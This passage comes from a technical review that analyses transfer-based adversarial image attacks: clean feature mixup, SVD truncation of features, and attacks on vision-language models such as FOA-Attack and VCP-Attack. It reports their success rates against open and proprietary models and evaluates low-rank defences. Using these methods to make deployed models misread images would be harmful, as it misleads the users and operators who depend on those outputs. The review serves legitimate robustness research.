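The blending step comes from *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Byun, Kwon and colleagues, 2023). They worried that a targeted attack settles early on a few features that push the surrogate towards the desired class, and that the target model might be insensitive to them. Their method, clean feature mixup, disturbs the surrogate's features during the attack so that the perturbation has to use more of them.

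Before the attack, the attacker runs a batch of 20 clean images through the surrogate and stores the outputs of certain layers. At each later step, each of these layers has a 10% chance of mixing. If it does, it blends the attacked image's features $X$ with the stored features $X^c$ of an image chosen at random from the batch:

$$X'=(1-\alpha)\odot X+\alpha\odot X^{c}.$$

Here $\alpha$ contains a random weight for each channel, drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.75, and $\odot$ multiplies each channel by its weight. On average, the clean features make up 37.5% of the mixture. The attacker then takes an ordinary gradient step through the altered network, using the logit loss, which is minus the logit of the desired class.

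Byun and colleagues mix features at every fully connected layer but only at the deeper convolutional layers, because mixing at earlier layers can disturb the attack too much. They store the features before the ReLU because it would discard the negative values. The method needs only one extra forward pass, and the time per image rises from 3.29 to 3.72 seconds.

They describe the mixing as competition. Mixing in an image's own clean features pulls the prediction back towards the true class, while mixing in another image's features pulls it towards that image's class. The perturbation has to reach the target class despite this interference.

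The gains are large. These are mean targeted success rates, in percent, on unseen convolutional models. The base attack, RDI, randomly resizes and pads the image and uses momentum and gradient smoothing.

| Surrogate | RDI | RDI with clean feature mixup |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44.0 | 72.0 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 64.7 | 78.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 28.8 | 62.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 4.9 | 32.9 |

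Much of the gain doesn't depend on what the attacker mixes in. With the adversarially trained surrogate and ten harder targets, the mean success rate was 41.0% without mixing and 61.9% with the full method. It was 59.2% when the attacker mixed in features from other attacked images instead of clean ones, and 55.7% when each image received only its own clean features. The last version keeps about 70% of the full method's gain. Many kinds of disturbance seem to help, as with the untargeted attacks.

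Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, looked more closely at the competition idea. They point out that clean features can oppose the attack only if mixing them in raises the attacker's loss, and that nothing in clean feature mixup optimises them to do so. They therefore add learned perturbations to the features. At each step, the attacker adjusts these perturbations to raise the loss and the pixels to lower it:

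$$\min_{x^{adv}}\ \max_{\Delta}\ L\big(f(x^{adv};\Delta),t\big),$$

where $\Delta$ stands for the feature perturbations at all layers. The attack still mixes in clean features as well. Liang and colleagues report significantly better targeted transfer than earlier methods, including clean feature mixup, although they warn that badly chosen feature perturbations can damage the attack. If stronger opposition helps, it is a little surprising that removing the largest part of the clean features would help too.

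### Subtracting the leading component

The truncated version changes only the clean features in the formula. If $\sigma_1u_1v_1^T$ is the leading component of $X^c$, the attacker uses

$$\tilde X^{c}=X^{c}-\sigma_1u_1v_1^{T}, \qquad X'=(1-\alpha)\odot X+\alpha\odot\tilde X^{c}.$$

Weng and colleagues print the formula with the two weights swapped, so $\alpha$ multiplies the attacked image's features. If they drew $\alpha$ from the same range as Byun and colleagues, the clean features would make up 62.5% of the mixture on average. This may be a misprint, but anyone reproducing the attack would need to check the code.

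Truncation affects the gradient much less directly here than in the untargeted attack, where the truncated path discards part of it. The clean features are constants, so the attacker never differentiates through the SVD. If $\varphi$ is the loss as a function of the mixed features, the gradient with respect to $X$ is

$$(1-\alpha)\odot\nabla\varphi(X').$$

The mixing shrinks some channels but doesn't remove any direction. Truncation matters only because it changes $X'$, the point at which the later layers compute their gradient.

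### The RankFeat finding

Weng and colleagues remove the leading component to reduce the surrogate's influence on the adversarial example. They take the operation from a method for out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike those a model was trained on. Classifiers are often overconfident on such inputs.

In *RankFeat* (2022), Song, Sebe and Wang compared the late-layer features of ImageNet photographs with those of images from classes outside ImageNet. The unfamiliar images tended to have a much larger first singular value, but their other singular values were similar to those of ImageNet images. On average, the component with the first singular value held 28.57% of the squared size of the features for ImageNet images, and between 35% and 42% for the four unfamiliar datasets. Removing this component changed the predicted class for most unfamiliar images but not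 for most ImageNet images.

RankFeat uses this difference to detect unfamiliar images. It removes the leading component, runs the rest through the remaining layers and computes $\log\sum_i e^{z_i}$ from the logits $z_i$. A low value suggests an unfamiliar image. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images, RankFeat combining two layers wrongly accepted 36.8% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 54.7% for the best earlier method. With the last block alone, it wrongly accepted 39.7%. That rate rose to 58.5% when only the leading component was kept, and to 57.9% when the two largest components were removed.

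A formula in the same paper suggests how a component can be large without deciding the class. After the last convolutional block, many networks average each channel over all positions and apply a weight matrix $W$. If $m$ is the vector that takes this average and $b$ is the bias, the logits are

$$z=\sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^{T}m)\,Wu_i+b.$$

Each component therefore adds a fixed pattern of class scores, $Wu_i$, scaled by its singular value and the average of its spatial map. Suppose the leading component adds 8 to each of three classes, while the other components together add 3, 1 and 0 to those classes. Removing the leading component lowers all three scores by 8 and leaves the prediction unchanged. The pattern would be less even in a real network, but the example fits the finding for ImageNet images.

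This weakens the idea that the leading component is the main evidence for an image's class. The clean images in the targeted attack are ImageNet-style photographs, so RankFeat's result suggests that most of them would keep their predicted class without that component. Song and colleagues found the large changes on unfamiliar images. Perhaps an attacked image's features behave more like those of an unfamiliar image, but truncated mixing does not remove the component from the attacked image's features.

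Later work has kept this interpretation. *RankFeat&RankWeight* (Song, Wang and Sebe, 2023) reports a similar pattern when the leading component of a deep layer's weight matrix is removed, and *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shinohara and Aizawa, 2026) connects these components with overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs.

But the effect may depend heavily on the network. Song and colleagues' main tests used a ResNetv2-101. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that, on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, RankFeat scored only 51.0% for unfamiliar images that are more similar to ImageNet and 53.9% for those that are less similar, where guessing would score 50%. ResNet-50 is also one of the surrogates in the targeted attacks, so the finding behind the method may not apply to it.

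### How much does truncation add?

With the same logit loss, truncated mixing raised the mean targeted success rate on ten convolutional models from 74.6% to 75.4% when the surrogate was ResNet-50, and from 78.4% to 80.4% when it was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The ten models include the ordinary ResNet-50, so the first pair of averages includes the surrogate itself. If success on that surrogate stayed at 98.4%, the gain on the other nine models was about 0.9 points.

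The baseline figures are identical to those Byun and colleagues published, so Weng and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the attack. Small differences in code or random choices could then contribute to the gain. Byun and colleagues tried four batch sizes with the adversarially trained surrogate, and mean success on their ten harder targets ranged from 61.0% to 61.9%. By this rough guide, a gain of 0.8 points could easily be variation of this kind. The 2-point gain is more convincing, though repeated runs with different random seeds would be stronger evidence.

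The same paper's new loss, NCE, helps more. It normalises the logits before computing cross-entropy, accounting for their spread and the margin between the desired class and the others. Combined with ordinary clean feature mixup, it raised mean success over all 16 target models from 58.2% to 62.4% with ResNet-50, from 71.0% to 74.7% with the adversarially trained version, and from 49.2% to 53.5% with DenseNet-121. Comparing the full attack with an older one therefore mostly measures the effect of the loss.

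Weng and colleagues also used the NCE loss to compare removing the leading component from the clean features with adding it to them. The mean success rates, in percent, were as follows.

| Surrogate | Targets | Component removed | Component added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ten convolutional models | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Ten convolutional models | 85.1 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | One robust model and five transformers | 24.8 | 25.7 |

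Removing the largest component clearly helped in the first two cases and slightly hurt in the third. But the third case has the targets that differ most from the surrogate, where removing something specific to the surrogate should help most.

These tables are hard to interpret because they have no row for unmodified clean features. Clean features already contain the component, so adding it doubles it, and removal could do better than addition only because doubling is harmful. The closest available baseline is ordinary clean feature mixup with the NCE loss, but that attack mixes at different layers.

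The two methods also mix features at different layers, which affects the comparison with the same logit loss. Byun and colleagues include the fully connected layers, while Weng and colleagues take their truncated features from high-level convolutional layers. A fully connected layer outputs a single column of numbers, a rank-one matrix, so subtracting its leading component would leave only zeros. Some of the reported gain may come from no longer mixing at the fully connected layers. Ruling this out would require mixing complete clean features at the same layers as the truncated ones.

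The size of the clean features could also explain the result. If the leading component holds 28.57% of their squared size, as Song and colleagues found for ImageNet images, removing it shrinks the features to $\sqrt{0.714}\approx0.85$ of their original length, while doubling it stretches them to $\sqrt{0.714+4\times0.286}\approx1.36$ times that length. The exact figures would differ for other networks and layers, but the ablation compares weak interference with much stronger interference as well as one direction with another. Size is a less likely explanation for a 4.6-point difference because Byun and colleagues found that success was not very sensitive to the range of $\alpha$. Still, scaling the complete clean features down to 85% would be an easy control.

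### Fitting the two results together

The two attacks differ in what they truncate and in what they have to achieve.

| | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Features decomposed | The attacked image's own | A clean image's |
| Leading component | Kept in a second path | Removed before mixing |
| Gradient passes through the SVD | Yes | No |
| Attacked image's full features | Sent through a separate path | Mixed with the clean features |
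| Aim | Any wrong class | One chosen class |

One possible explanation for both results is that the leading component of a photograph mostly contains evidence for that photograph's class. An untargeted attacker wants to destroy this evidence in the attacked image, so it helps to give the component extra weight in the loss, as Weng and colleagues' untargeted attack does. A targeted attacker has to build up evidence for a new class, and strong evidence for another class in the clean features interferes with that, so it would make sense to remove the component.

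A small calculation shows how this could work with cross-entropy. If the mixed features give logits of 2 for the desired class, 4 for the clean image's class and 1 for the attacked image's true class, the softmax probabilities are 0.11, 0.84 and 0.04. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is its probability, minus 1 for the desired class. Minimizing the loss therefore pushes the other two logits down, with about 95% of the push on the clean image's class and 5% on the true class. If truncation lowers the clean image's logit from 4 to 1, the push is split equally between the two.

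The target model never receives the clean image's features. To succeed on that model, the adversarial example has to overcome its own true class, so optimizing against the clean image's class may be partly wasted. But interference from the clean image is also supposed to make the perturbation use more features. Truncation could help by reducing excessive interference while leaving enough to have this effect, which would fit Liang and colleagues' warning about badly chosen perturbations.

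The calculation doesn't carry over directly to the logit loss, which depends only on the desired class. If the later layers were linear, the gradient of that class's logit would be the same whatever clean image the attacker mixed in, so truncation can matter only through nonlinear steps such as ReLU. For example, let the attacked image have features $\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$ and the clean image $\mathrm{diag}(9,1)$, and suppose the score for the desired class is $\max(0,\,X'_{22}-X'_{11})$, where $X'$ is the mixture. Mixing them equally gives $\mathrm{diag}(5,2.5)$, so the score is zero and has no gradient. Removing the leading component from the clean image changes the mixture to $\mathrm{diag}(0.5,2.5)$, which makes the score positive and restores the gradient. However, if the score were $\max(0,\,X'_{11}+X'_{22}-5)$, the same truncation would remove the gradient.

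Experiments support part of this account. Mixing the leading component into the untargeted attack improved transfer, and in most of the targeted results above, removing that component from the clean features worked better than adding it. The table's differences in what each attack decomposes and what it differentiates follow from the attacks' formulas.

The claim about what the component contains is conjecture. Eigen-CAM's heat maps suggest that it often covers the main object, but an object's location does not identify its class. RankFeat's results on familiar images are evidence against the claim. The argument that the leading map has no negative entries also would not apply to features that clean feature mixup stores before the ReLU, where values can be negative.

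Even if the component contained class evidence, that evidence would rarely be for the attacked image's true class. With random shuffling in a batch of 20, an image receives its own clean features only one time in 20 on average. The rest of the time, truncation removes a component of another image, usually from another class. The method therefore does not mainly erase the source class from the attack.

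Whether the change from untargeted to targeted attacks matters is also untested. The papers differ in the attack's aim, in the image whose features they decompose, and in how they treat the component. Running each attack with both aims, and with the leading component, the remainder and the complete features, could separate these effects. If removing the component from clean features also helped untargeted attacks, the explanation would have to be the mixing, not the difficulty of reaching a chosen class.

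## Does the argument hold for vision-language models?

The argument is weaker for vision-language models, which take an image and a question as input and produce a text answer. In their image encoders, the largest component of an image's features may come from a few unusually strong channels or patches instead of the main object. Several attacks that compress features do transfer to these models, but they choose what to keep in other ways. Their ablations mostly don't separate the effect of compression from the effects of the attack's other parts.

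### How an image reaches the language model

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a typical vision-language model. A vision encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a vector, called a patch token. A projector converts the patch tokens into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. The language model then writes its answer from the converted tokens and the user's question.

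An encoder that splits a 336 × 336-pixel image into 14 × 14-pixel patches produces 24 × 24 = 576 patch tokens. If each token has 1,024 numbers, the tokens form a 1,024 × 576 feature matrix, which an attacker could truncate like any other. Many encoders also produce one extra token that summarises the whole image.

The best-known encoder is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which trains an image encoder and a text encoder to give an image and its caption similar vectors. *V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that most current vision-language models use CLIP-like encoders and that most transfer attacks on them use CLIP-like surrogates. These encoders are public, and an attacker can compute gradients through one without running a language model. The target may have a very similar encoder, in which case a successful attack is weaker evidence of transfer between different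 networks.

To transfer to a vision-language model, a perturbation must first change the features in the target's encoder. That change must then pass through the projector and the language model and alter the text. Zhang and colleagues found signs of problems at both steps. They ranked an image's patches by their importance to each model and took the top fifth for each. They then measured the overlap between two models as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either.

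The overlap between a CLIP encoder and SigLIP, a similar encoder with different training, was 0.156. Between the same CLIP encoder and the vision-language model LLaVA, it was 0.112, close to the roughly 0.111 expected by chance. Two randomly chosen fifths of the patches would share 4% of all patches and together cover 36%. A map that also took account of the image's caption had a higher overlap with LLaVA, at 0.223.

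These are importance maps, not leading singular vectors, so they provide only indirect evidence about truncation. But they suggest that the most prominent spatial pattern in a surrogate encoder may not be the one the target depends on.

### Steering tokens towards a layer's weakest directions

Many layers in vision-language models multiply each token by a weight matrix $W$. The singular value $\sigma_j$ is the factor by which $W$ stretches or shrinks the token's component along the right singular vector $v_j$. If a token lies mostly along directions with tiny singular values, the layer removes most of it. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in an untargeted attack called SSGRA.

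For tokens $h_1,\dots,h_N$ with $n$ numbers each, they measure

$$\Psi=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{j=n-s+1}^{n}\left(\frac{v_j^{T}h_i}{\|h_i\|}\right)^2,$$

the average share of a token's squared length that lies in the $s$ weakest directions. SSGRA changes the pixels so as to increase this share at selected layers. It can also reduce the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked tokens, which an older attack, BSA, does on its own.

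The weakest directions of a layer's weight matrix can be the leading directions of the features it receives. Suppose that an image has two tokens, $(0.1,5)$ and $(-0.1,5)$, and that the layer's weight matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(3,\,0.01)$. The features have a singular value of 7.07 along the second coordinate and 0.14 along the first. The layer turns the tokens into $(0.3,0.05)$ and $(-0.3,0.05)$, which have a singular value of 0.07 along the second coordinate and 0.42 along the first. Rank-1 truncation before this layer would therefore keep only the second coordinate, which the layer almost removes. So SSGRA's success doesn't imply that the trailing directions of the features are the useful ones.

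Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested SSGRA on three open models, Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters), LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 billion). They asked each model what an ImageNet photograph showed, using 100 images for every combination of attack and perturbation limit. The tests were white-box, meaning the attacker had full access to the model. SSGRA and the six baseline attacks each ran for 1,000 steps.

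The perturbation limits ranged from 0.002 to 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is standard, that is about 0.5 to 1.3 on the 0–255 scale, compared with the usual 16 for transfer attacks. BERTScore and ROUGE-L compare the answer for the attacked image with the answer for the clean one. BERTScore measures similarity of meaning and ROUGE-L measures shared sequences of words, so lower scores mean a stronger attack.

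The middle columns show how far SSGRA scored below the strongest baseline, at the limit where the difference was largest. The last column shows the share of non-attention weight matrices whose smallest singular value was below 0.001.

| Model | BERTScore F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | Matrices with a tiny singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 19.74% | 95.57% | 24.90% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.46% | 18.90% | 27.67% |
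| Gemma 3 | 0.80% | 3.07% | 12.22% |

For Qwen2.5-VL, the paper reports a larger ROUGE-L gain of 97.93% at a limit of 0.004. But the scores at that limit, 0.232 for the best baseline and 0.028 for SSGRA, work out to a gain of 87.9%.

The BERTScore gain on Qwen2.5-VL may also come partly from a few extreme cases. At the limit with the 19.74% gain, SSGRA's scores had a standard deviation of 0.206, compared with 0.042 at the limit just below. About eight scores of zero among the 100 answers, perhaps from empty answers, would explain the larger spread. The other answers would then average about 0.75, which is roughly 12% below the best baseline and still a clear improvement.

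The result for Gemma 3 is much less convincing. The 0.80% gain is about 0.007 on the score, roughly twice the standard error of each average. BSA was slightly stronger than SSGRA by BERTScore at one limit on Gemma 3 and at one on LLaVA-1.5. SSGRA also had a tuning advantage because the researchers chose its layers by testing each one on a small validation set.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attribute the differences between models to the number of near-zero singular values. Gemma 3 fits this explanation because it has the fewest matrices with such values and the smallest gains. But they also describe Qwen2.5-VL as having the highest proportion of these matrices, although LLaVA-1.5 has a higher proportion at every threshold in their own counts. The counts also include any matrix with at least one tiny singular value, so they don't measure how many weak directions each matrix has.

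The evidence that weak directions matter is better within Qwen2.5-VL. Tuning there set the weight of the similarity term to zero, so the attack's whole effect came from steering tokens towards the weak directions. Steering them towards the strongest directions instead did only minor damage. A further control that steered them towards random directions would show whether the weak directions are especially harmful or the strong ones especially harmless.

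The researchers also ran BSA, an ordinary attack that takes no account of singular vectors, on 100 images to check whether it moves tokens in the same way. The tokens' share in the ten weakest directions rose at two kinds of matrix in the feed-forward layers, while their share in the ten strongest stayed the same or fell. The attention layers showed no such trend. The researchers also followed the optimisation step by step on Gemma 3 and presented two examples in which alignment with the weakest directions rose steadily.

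This rise may be a side effect of any disturbance to the tokens, adversarial or not. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, a random vector has on average 0.25% of its squared length in any ten directions. If training has matched the weights to normal images, clean tokens may have less than this in the weak directions, and almost any disturbance would increase the share there. Testing random noise that changes the features as much as BSA does would show how much of the rise is specific to adversarial attacks.

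Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues left testing transfer to future work. Their results show that weak weight directions can help disrupt a model the attacker can see. Another model has different weight matrices, so a perturbation that pushes tokens into the first model's weak directions may not push them into the second model's.

### When a few channels or tokens dominate

Ranking components by size becomes a problem if a few entries are far larger than the rest. Nie and colleagues found that a few channels with high activations dominated the average patch token in a large CLIP encoder. The tokens with the highest activations in those channels had unusually large norms. The same channels were prominent in the summary token, which suggests that they hold information about the whole image.

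The leading component of such a feature matrix may therefore reflect the outlying channels or tokens rather than the main object. This is an inference, since Nie and colleagues compared channel activations but didn't compute singular components. A rough calculation shows that this could easily happen.

Suppose one channel of the earlier 1,024 × 576 matrix has the value $a$ at every position, and all other entries are independent random numbers with standard deviation $s$. The constant channel alone is a rank-one matrix with singular value $\sqrt{576}\,a=24a$. The largest singular value of the random part is about $(\sqrt{1024}+\sqrt{576})\,s=56s$, so the channel dominates once $a$ exceeds about $2.3s$. A typical token has length $\sqrt{1024}\,s=32s$, so a single token could dominate if it were about 1.75 times as long as the others. Real features are far from random, and the thresholds would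 be higher if the object itself produced a large component.

In the first case the leading spatial map would be almost flat, and in the second it would have one bright patch. Neither map would outline the object the way Eigen-CAM maps often did for convolutional networks. An experimenter could test this by comparing the leading map with the object's known outline, before and after removing the outlying channels.

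Even so, a component full of outliers may be useful to an attacker. If the dominant channels describe the whole image, changing them could alter that description. LRS-Attack reportedly works with vision transformers as surrogates, though its sparse part may absorb some of the outliers.

Nie and colleagues wanted to change one object in the model's description, such as a dog into a cat, without changing the rest. They argue that information about the whole image interferes with this, so they instead attack the encoder's value features, which the last attention layer computes from each token before mixing information between patches. The dominant channels are much weaker in these features.

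In the V-Attack paper's example image, value features also matched words better than patch tokens did. The highest cosine similarity between a patch and the word "dog" was 0.28 for value features and 0.22 for patch tokens. For "horse", it was 0.33 and 0.25. Across several vision-language models, V-Attack raised the success rate by an average of 36% over earlier attacks.

Using value features partly resembles removing the largest component in a targeted attack, because both weaken what is dominant. But value features come from a learned weight matrix rather than truncation, and they keep many directions. V-Attack also refines the features with an extra attention step and uses text to select the patches that show the object, so we can't tell from its overall gain how much weakening the dominant channels contributes.

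### Summarising patches by clustering

Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, compress patch tokens in another way. Their targeted attack, FOA-Attack, is designed to make a model describe one photograph as if it were another. Like earlier attacks, it makes the two images' summary tokens more alike, but it also compares their patch tokens. Because patch tokens are repetitive, it first groups them into a few clusters and replaces each cluster with its average.

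Clustering is also a low-rank approximation. If we replace each of the 576 tokens with the average of its cluster, the matrix has at most one distinct column per cluster. With three clusters, its rank is at most 3, so by the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem its squared error is at least that of rank-3 truncation.

But FOA-Attack then gives every cluster the same weight, whatever its size. It matches the clusters of the two images by optimal transport, which pairs up two sets of points so that the total distance between paired points is as small as possible. Suppose that 540 tokens show sky and all equal $(1,0)$, while 36 show a bird and all equal $(0,1)$. The singular values are $\sqrt{540}\approx23.2$ and $\sqrt{36}=6$, so rank-1 truncation keeps only the sky. With two clusters, the bird has the same weight as the sky. Clustering can therefore strengthen the small components that rank-1 truncation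 would remove.

Jia and colleagues used three CLIP encoders as surrogates and counted an attack as successful if a language model judged the descriptions of the attacked and desired images similar enough. These are the percentages of 1,000 images on which FOA-Attack and M-Attack, the strongest earlier method, succeeded. The target models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

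| Target | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 52.6 | 70.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 68.3 | 79.6 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 23.0 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 44.8 | 53.4 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6.0 | 11.9 |

The attack clearly transfers, but it also weights the three surrogates in a new way, so its overall success rates don't show how much clustering adds. Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 100 of the images, removing one part at a time. The full attack succeeded on 81% of them against GPT-4o and 16% against Claude 3.5. The rates fell to 76% and 12% without the comparison of patch tokens, 78% and 14% without the comparison of summary tokens, and 79% and 13% without the new weighting.

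The full attack uses three clusters and, if that fails, tries again with five. With three clusters alone, it succeeded on 76% and 12% of images, the same rates as without comparing patch tokens, so the comparison helped only when the attack made a second attempt. Adding attempts with eight and then ten clusters raised the rates to 84% and 18% and increased computing time from 113 to 410 minutes.

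It is therefore unclear whether more clusters help or more attempts do. Against GPT-4o, the second attempt succeeded in five of the 24 cases where the first had failed, but a second run with three clusters might also have succeeded in some of them, because the attack crops the images at random. If more clusters do help, that would favour less compression.

Neither ablation compares clustered tokens with the full set. Jia and colleagues show that adding patch information is associated with better transfer, at least when the attack has a second attempt. To attribute the improvement to compression, they would need to compare against an attack that matches all 576 tokens directly, with the same surrogates and number of attempts.

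### Projecting features onto chosen directions

An attacker can keep the part of an image's features that matters for a particular meaning, rather than the largest part. *Attacking Gray-Box Large Vision-Language Models with Adaptive SVD-Structured Adversarial Alignment* (2026) does this by using an SVD to build a subspace from the meaning of texts, then projecting the visual features onto it. The attacker sees only the target's vision encoder and writes a text for the image to match.

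One standard way to do this is to stack the vectors of several texts as the rows of a matrix, take its $k$ leading right singular vectors as the columns of $V_k$, and replace a visual feature $f$ with $V_kV_k^{T}f$. This projection keeps the leading directions of the texts, which may be trailing directions for the image. For example, if $f=(10,1)$ and all the texts lie along the second coordinate, the projection is $(0,1)$, so the larger component of $f$ is lost.

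The attack reportedly transfers well between vision-language models. But besides the projection, it uses a language model to expand the texts, matches them to detailed visual features by optimal transport, and includes design changes meant to improve transfer between CLIP-like encoders. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the projection improves transfer. A direct test would compare attacks using the text subspace, the full features, and a random subspace of the same dimension as the text subspace, with everything else kept the same.

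*VCP-Attack* (Zhao, Du and colleagues) uses reference images instead of texts. Some show the desired content, and others resemble the original image. The attack applies PCA to the features of these images and the attacked image together, and keeps the leading directions. Within this subspace, it moves the attacked image's features towards those of the first group and away from those of the second. It succeeded on 94.2% of images on average across seven open models and on 83.1% across three proprietary ones.

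PCA finds useful directions here partly because of how the attacker chose the images. If the two groups are equally large, with averages at $m$ and $-m$ and a variance of $w$ in every direction within each group, then the overall variance is $\|m\|^2+w$ along $m$ and $w$ in every perpendicular direction. The first component therefore lies along the line between the two averages, which is the direction in which the attack needs to move. The leading component of a single image's features is not similarly guaranteed to separate two meanings.

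Zhao and colleagues also measured whether different encoders share their leading directions, which is part of the premise missing from the theory. They ran 1,000 images through eight CLIP-style encoders and applied PCA to each encoder's outputs. With ten components, each image gets ten scores per encoder, and they compared the spaces these scores span between encoders. Their measure is 0 if two spaces are at right angles and 1 if they are the same.

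The average was 0.598 for the ten leading components, 0.115 for the ten smallest and 0.0095 for random directions. Projecting one encoder's features onto another's ten leading components kept 16.8% of the features' variance, compared with 0.35% for the ten smallest.

This is the best evidence so far that large components are shared more than small ones, but it concerns differences between many images, not the components of one image. All eight encoders learned to match images with captions, so they may share more than an ordinary surrogate and target would. Even the smallest components are partly shared between encoders, since they overlapped about 12 times as much as random directions would.

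Zhao and colleagues report that ablations support their projection. Replacing PCA with an autoencoder lowered the average success rate on the open models from 94.2% to 90.9%, and fixing the subspace instead of updating it during the attack lowered the rate to 92.7%. In Liu and colleagues' query attacks, by contrast, the autoencoder helped and PCA didn't.

Both variants still compress the features, so the small differences reflect how the features are compressed, not whether compressing them helps. Other parts of the attack mattered more. Success fell to 86.2% without the images that the attack moves away from, and to 87.6% with four surrogate encoders instead of eight.

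The same tests cast doubt on the benefit of clustering. Averaged over the seven open models, FOA-Attack succeeded on 70.9% of images and M-Attack on 71.9%. Jia and colleagues had found FOA-Attack clearly better, but the two groups defined success differently. Zhao and colleagues asked a language model whether the description was closer to the original or the desired content, while Jia and colleagues required the description to resemble one of the desired image.

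## Do transferred attacks survive when the target model is compressed?

Transferred attacks mostly survive when the target is compressed. In the most direct test of feature compression, which limited how much the attack could change each pixel, more than 80% of the accuracy loss remained after the defenders removed the weaker directions from the target's last layer of features. Networks with low-rank weights sometimes resist transferred attacks much better, but that may be largely because they are different networks from the surrogate.

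Compressing the target model also tests whether the perturbations that transfer act through the leading components. If they do, a target that keeps only those components should stay vulnerable, but if they act through the trailing directions, removing those should protect it.

### What a truncated target can reveal

Truncation blocks a perturbation in a trailing direction only while the perturbation is small. In the earlier example of the feature matrix $\mathrm{diag}(10,1+t)$, where the attacker controls $t$, rank-1 truncation drops the second entry as long as $1+t$ stays between −10 and 10. Outside that range, the attacked entry becomes the leading component, so truncation keeps it and drops the 10. Projecting every image onto the same fixed directions avoids this problem.

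Low-rank weights also act as a fixed filter. A layer with weights $W=USV^T$ removes any change to its input that is orthogonal to the columns of $V$. But training determines $V$, and its columns need not match the large components of any image's features. The remaining directions may also have larger singular values than before, which would amplify the changes that pass through more strongly. Experiments that compress weights are therefore poor evidence about which feature components a perturbation uses.

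### Removing directions from the target's features

Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, projected a trained network's last hidden layer onto a fixed subspace. For an image $x$, this layer produces a vector $\phi(x)$, and the score for class $c$ is $\beta_c^T\phi(x)$. They averaged $\phi(x)\phi(x)^T$ over the training images and gave each eigenvector $u_i$ of the result, with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, a score for each class:

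$$s_c(u_i)=\lambda_i\,(\beta_c^{T}u_i)^2 .$$

The defence keeps the highest-scoring directions for each class (ten per class on CIFAR-10) and removes the rest. The defender can build this projection into the last layer's weights, so it takes no extra time.

The score depends on both the size of a component and how much the classifier uses it. In the earlier example of a large component that the classifier barely uses, the squared sizes were 100 and 1 and the weights were 0.1 and 5. The scores would be 1 and 25, so this method would keep the smaller component. It therefore tests a slightly different idea from plain truncation.

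The table shows the percent accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when each pixel can change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The last four rows show results for different kinds of adversarial training. "Full" is the original network, and "projected" is the network with the defence.

| Training | Built on full, tested on full | Built on full, tested on projected | Built on projected, tested on projected | Built on projected, tested on full |
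|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 42.2 | 46.0 | 43.3 | 34.8 |
| IAT | 44.8 | 49.1 | 47.0 | 35.8 |
| C&W | 40.0 | 45.5 | 42.6 | 3.9 |
| TRADES | 52.0 | 54.3 | 53.5 | 51.7 |

The projection blocks a small part of the attack. With ordinary training, the attack lowers the full network's accuracy by 94 points, from 95.3%, and the projected network's by 78 points, from 88.5%, so 83% of the loss remains. With the four kinds of adversarial training, between 87% and 90% remains. The two versions are identical up to the last layer, so if only the full network gets an image wrong, the discarded directions must be responsible. This happens for some images, but the kept directions are enough to cause most of the loss in accuracy.

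The defence helps less against an attacker who knows about it. For the adversarially trained networks, the projection adds 2.3 to 5.5 points of accuracy against attack images built on the full network, but only 1.1 to 2.6 points against those built on the projected network. Singh and colleagues also tested a leading robust model against AutoAttack, a suite of stronger attacks, and found that the defence raised its accuracy from 59.5% to 60.7%.

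The last column bears on the report's main question because the surrogate there has fewer feature directions and the target has all of them. For all four adversarially trained networks, images built on the projected network fooled the full network more often than images built on the full network itself, though the difference was tiny for TRADES. This may not mean that truncation improves transfer, because an attacker with full access to a network should be able to do at least as well by attacking it directly. The ordinary attack must have missed some perturbations, so the projection may have made the optimisation easier without making the perturbation more general. The C&W result is particularly odd, and someone should repeat the experiment before relying on it, because the images fooled the full network almost every time but the projected network they were built to fool still classified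 42.6% of them correctly.

### Training a target to have low-rank features

Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, instead trained networks to produce low-rank features. They added a term to the training loss that penalises features which a low-rank linear map can't reproduce. The map isn't used when the network classifies images. "Low-rank" here means that the features of the whole dataset lie close to one low-dimensional subspace, so a single image's feature matrix need not have a dominant component.

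They report that projecting the features after ordinary training does not make a network robust. One likely reason is that an ordinary network's last hidden layer already had an effective rank of about 10 on CIFAR-10, so a projection removes little. This fits the small gains in the previous table.

These are percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10 after 20 attack steps. The researchers built the transferred images with a network that had the same architecture but no low-rank term.

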